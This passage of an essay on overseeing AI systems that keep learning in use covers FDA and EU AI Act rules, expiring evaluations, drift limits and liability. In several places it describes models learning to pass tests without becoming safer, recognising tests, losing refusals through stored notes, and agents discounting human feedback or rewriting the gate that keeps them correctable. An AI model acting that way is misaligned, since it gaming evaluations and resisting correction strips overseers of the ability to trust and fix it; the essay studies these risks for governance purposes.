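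One barrier may be the amount of labelled data. Suppose a protocol requires evidence, at the usual 5% significance level, that a retrained device detects more than 85% of cases of a disease. A device that really detects 90% would need about 280 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of passing. A hospital that confirms five cases a week would take just over a year to collect them, so a copy that adapts to that hospital alone could not pass such a test every month.

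The FDA is also paying more attention to devices already in use. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure performance in real use. Congress has told it to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

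The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions learning systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and to AI in certain products that already need safety checks under other EU laws.

Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lending model wrongly rejects people from one district, the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. If the bank retrains the model only on the loans it made, the new data cannot correct the error. The article requires the provider to address such feedback loops but sets no numerical limit.

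Article 43 determines when a system needs a new assessment. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that

- the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and
- affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exception covers changes to the system and to its performance, and for some systems the changes in performance are much harder to determine in advance. The provider of the filter that learns from appeals could state both the update rule and its effect, which is that a request passes after six successful appeals. The provider of a language model that learns from its users could describe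 the update rule completely and still not know how the model will behave. That provider could instead commit to keeping performance within a stated range, and use a gate to block any update that would take performance outside it.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. A vague description could exempt almost any change, and a very precise one could exclude useful learning. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it would both choose the range of changes and judge whether that range was adequate.

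A change that the provider did not plan requires a new assessment if it affects compliance, but the provider may have to test the system again to find out whether it does. The Act's monitoring rules should help. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life, and the system must keep automatic logs that help to identify substantial modifications.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Learning does not by itself make a system high-risk. Coding assistants are not on the Act's list, so these duties would not cover Cursor's models in ordinary use, however often the company retrained them.

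### Test results that expire

An institution can let its approval lapse unless someone renews the evidence, instead of approving changes in advance. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) for the US Department of Defense, where most of them work. They describe learning as "internal drift" and make continued assurance depend on retesting the system periodically or after particular events. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also wants evaluators to report how long their results will remain valid.

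To set an expiry date, an evaluator needs to know how much each update can change the system's behaviour. Suppose a system has a tested failure rate of at most 0.1% and each update affects at most 0.05% of cases. By the bound $R_0 + ke$, the failure rate can't exceed 1% within the first 18 updates. At one update every five hours, the test result would be valid for 90 hours. If each update affected a hundredth as many cases, it would be valid for just over a year. Without a limit on the effect of an update, the evaluator has no basis for choosing between these two periods.

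For a medical device with one well-defined task, frequent retesting may be practical. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (2021), by Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues, argues for monitoring devices after approval and running standardised tests while they learn. Repeating the same test makes it easier to notice that a device has lost an ability, but it also brings back the problem of updates that improve test results without improving the device.

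Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that frequent retesting would work for general-purpose systems. They would like developers to build these systems to pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict their behaviour. They expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade only some developers, and they leave how to regulate the rest to future work.

### Drift limits, logs and fixed parts

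Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic retest if it moves further. This would tie retests to changes in the system, whereas a fixed schedule could be too early or too late. It is difficult to find a distance that reflects behaviour. For example, the score that the filter that learns from appeals gives a request can fall a long way while the filter still blocks it, and then a small further fall lets the request through. The certified boxes in the previous section solve this problem for a stated property, though so far only for small models or small parts of larger ones.

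Developers could also keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use, so that investigators could work out how its behaviour changed. To explain the goblins, OpenAI had to audit its training data and rewards, which it could do because it still had both. But a log alone does not show which update caused a failure, so investigators might have to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the results. The logs could also contain private conversations, which users may want the company to delete.

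Barez proposes separating the stable parts of a model from the parts that learn, which addresses a different danger. A model's safety training is in the same weights as its other abilities, so new learning can overwrite it. If developers could put the safety behaviour in a part that never changes, ordinary learning could not erase it. But stored notes can still change the behaviour, as they did for the coding agent whose refusals fell. A separate, fixed filter on the outputs would avoid this problem, but it could still miss new kinds of harm.

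The most demanding proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators see a model's behaviour in real time. They would need lasting access to its weights, training data and updates, and would have to work much more closely with developers than a single audit requires. Barez also warns that a model may learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer. Testing a saved copy prevents this, but does not help if the model has already learned to recognise tests from ordinary use.

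Inspecting the model's internal mechanisms might reveal problems before its answers change. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check whether those features still worked after each batch of updates. This could take less work than trying thousands of prompts. Barez acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that researchers have no mature way to follow a model's mechanisms as it learns. Researchers would also have to check the features' connections, because the features could remain intact while another part of the model stopped responding to them.

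### Testing whether a system still accepts correction

All these proposals assume that developers can correct a system once they find a problem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that evaluators should test this assumption directly. They are mainly concerned with agents that can change how they learn. Such an agent might keep performing well while giving less and less weight to human feedback. Guarantees about learning would not rule this out, because they assume a particular update rule. For example, the regret bound for exponential weights applies only while the system uses exponential weights.

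Wang and colleagues call a system "teachable" if it can still take in corrections after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. In one of their proposed tests, evaluators give the system a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much it changes. In another, the system has to unlearn a behaviour within set limits on examples and computing. The correction should also carry over to new cases, since a system that memorised only the corrected examples would repeat the error elsewhere. Wang and colleagues would reject any change that takes the system below a minimum level of teachability, even one that improves performance.

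Their experimental evidence is slight. On a small artificial classification task, they compared a model that stopped training at a fixed limit with one that continued. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same correction then raised accuracy on held-out correction data by 0.50 percentage points for the first model and 0.44 for the second. They predicted a difference in this direction, but the reported spread of each figure is more than five times the difference. They present the experiment as an illustration, and it does not show that real agents lose teachability in this way.

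An agent that can rewrite its own update rule might also rewrite the gate meant to protect its teachability. Wang and colleagues therefore want the gate to be outside the agent's control, for example in an external approval system or protected hardware. A system that learns readily from corrections may also learn readily from false ones. Restricting corrections to a protected channel would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to decide who may use the channel. A test of teachability describes the agent only at the time of the test, so evaluators would have to repeat it as the agent changes.

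### Who is responsible for what a system learns

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may seem unfair to blame the maker of a learning system if nobody can predict what the system will do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and predict its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns in use acts on rules it acquired after leaving the factory, and according to Matthias, neither its maker nor its operator can predict them, even in principle. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ideas of responsibility cannot deal with some of the harm they cause.

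The reply is that responsibility does not require anyone to foresee the particular output. Courts already accept this in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though nobody could reasonably have foreseen the explosion.

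The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that learns from the public. Microsoft could not have predicted Tay's individual tweets, but it had prepared for many kinds of abuse, so it knew that users might try to make the chatbot offensive. Even if a developer cannot control a learning system's later outputs, it controls whether to release the system, which update rule to use, and whether to add a gate, a monitor or a way to restore an earlier version. A developer that knows it cannot predict a system well enough for a dangerous use has a reason not to release it for that use.

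This reply does not cover a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Emergent misalignment, for example, could reasonably have surprised a developer before researchers reported it in 2025, but a developer who now trains a model on insecure code has been warned. Responsibility can also be hard to divide when several parties shape what a system learns. If a hospital's copy of a device learns from mistakes in the hospital's own records, both the maker and the hospital may have contributed to the harm. Update logs would help a court decide how much each is responsible.

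The law can also let injured people claim compensation from a company without proving that it was at fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.
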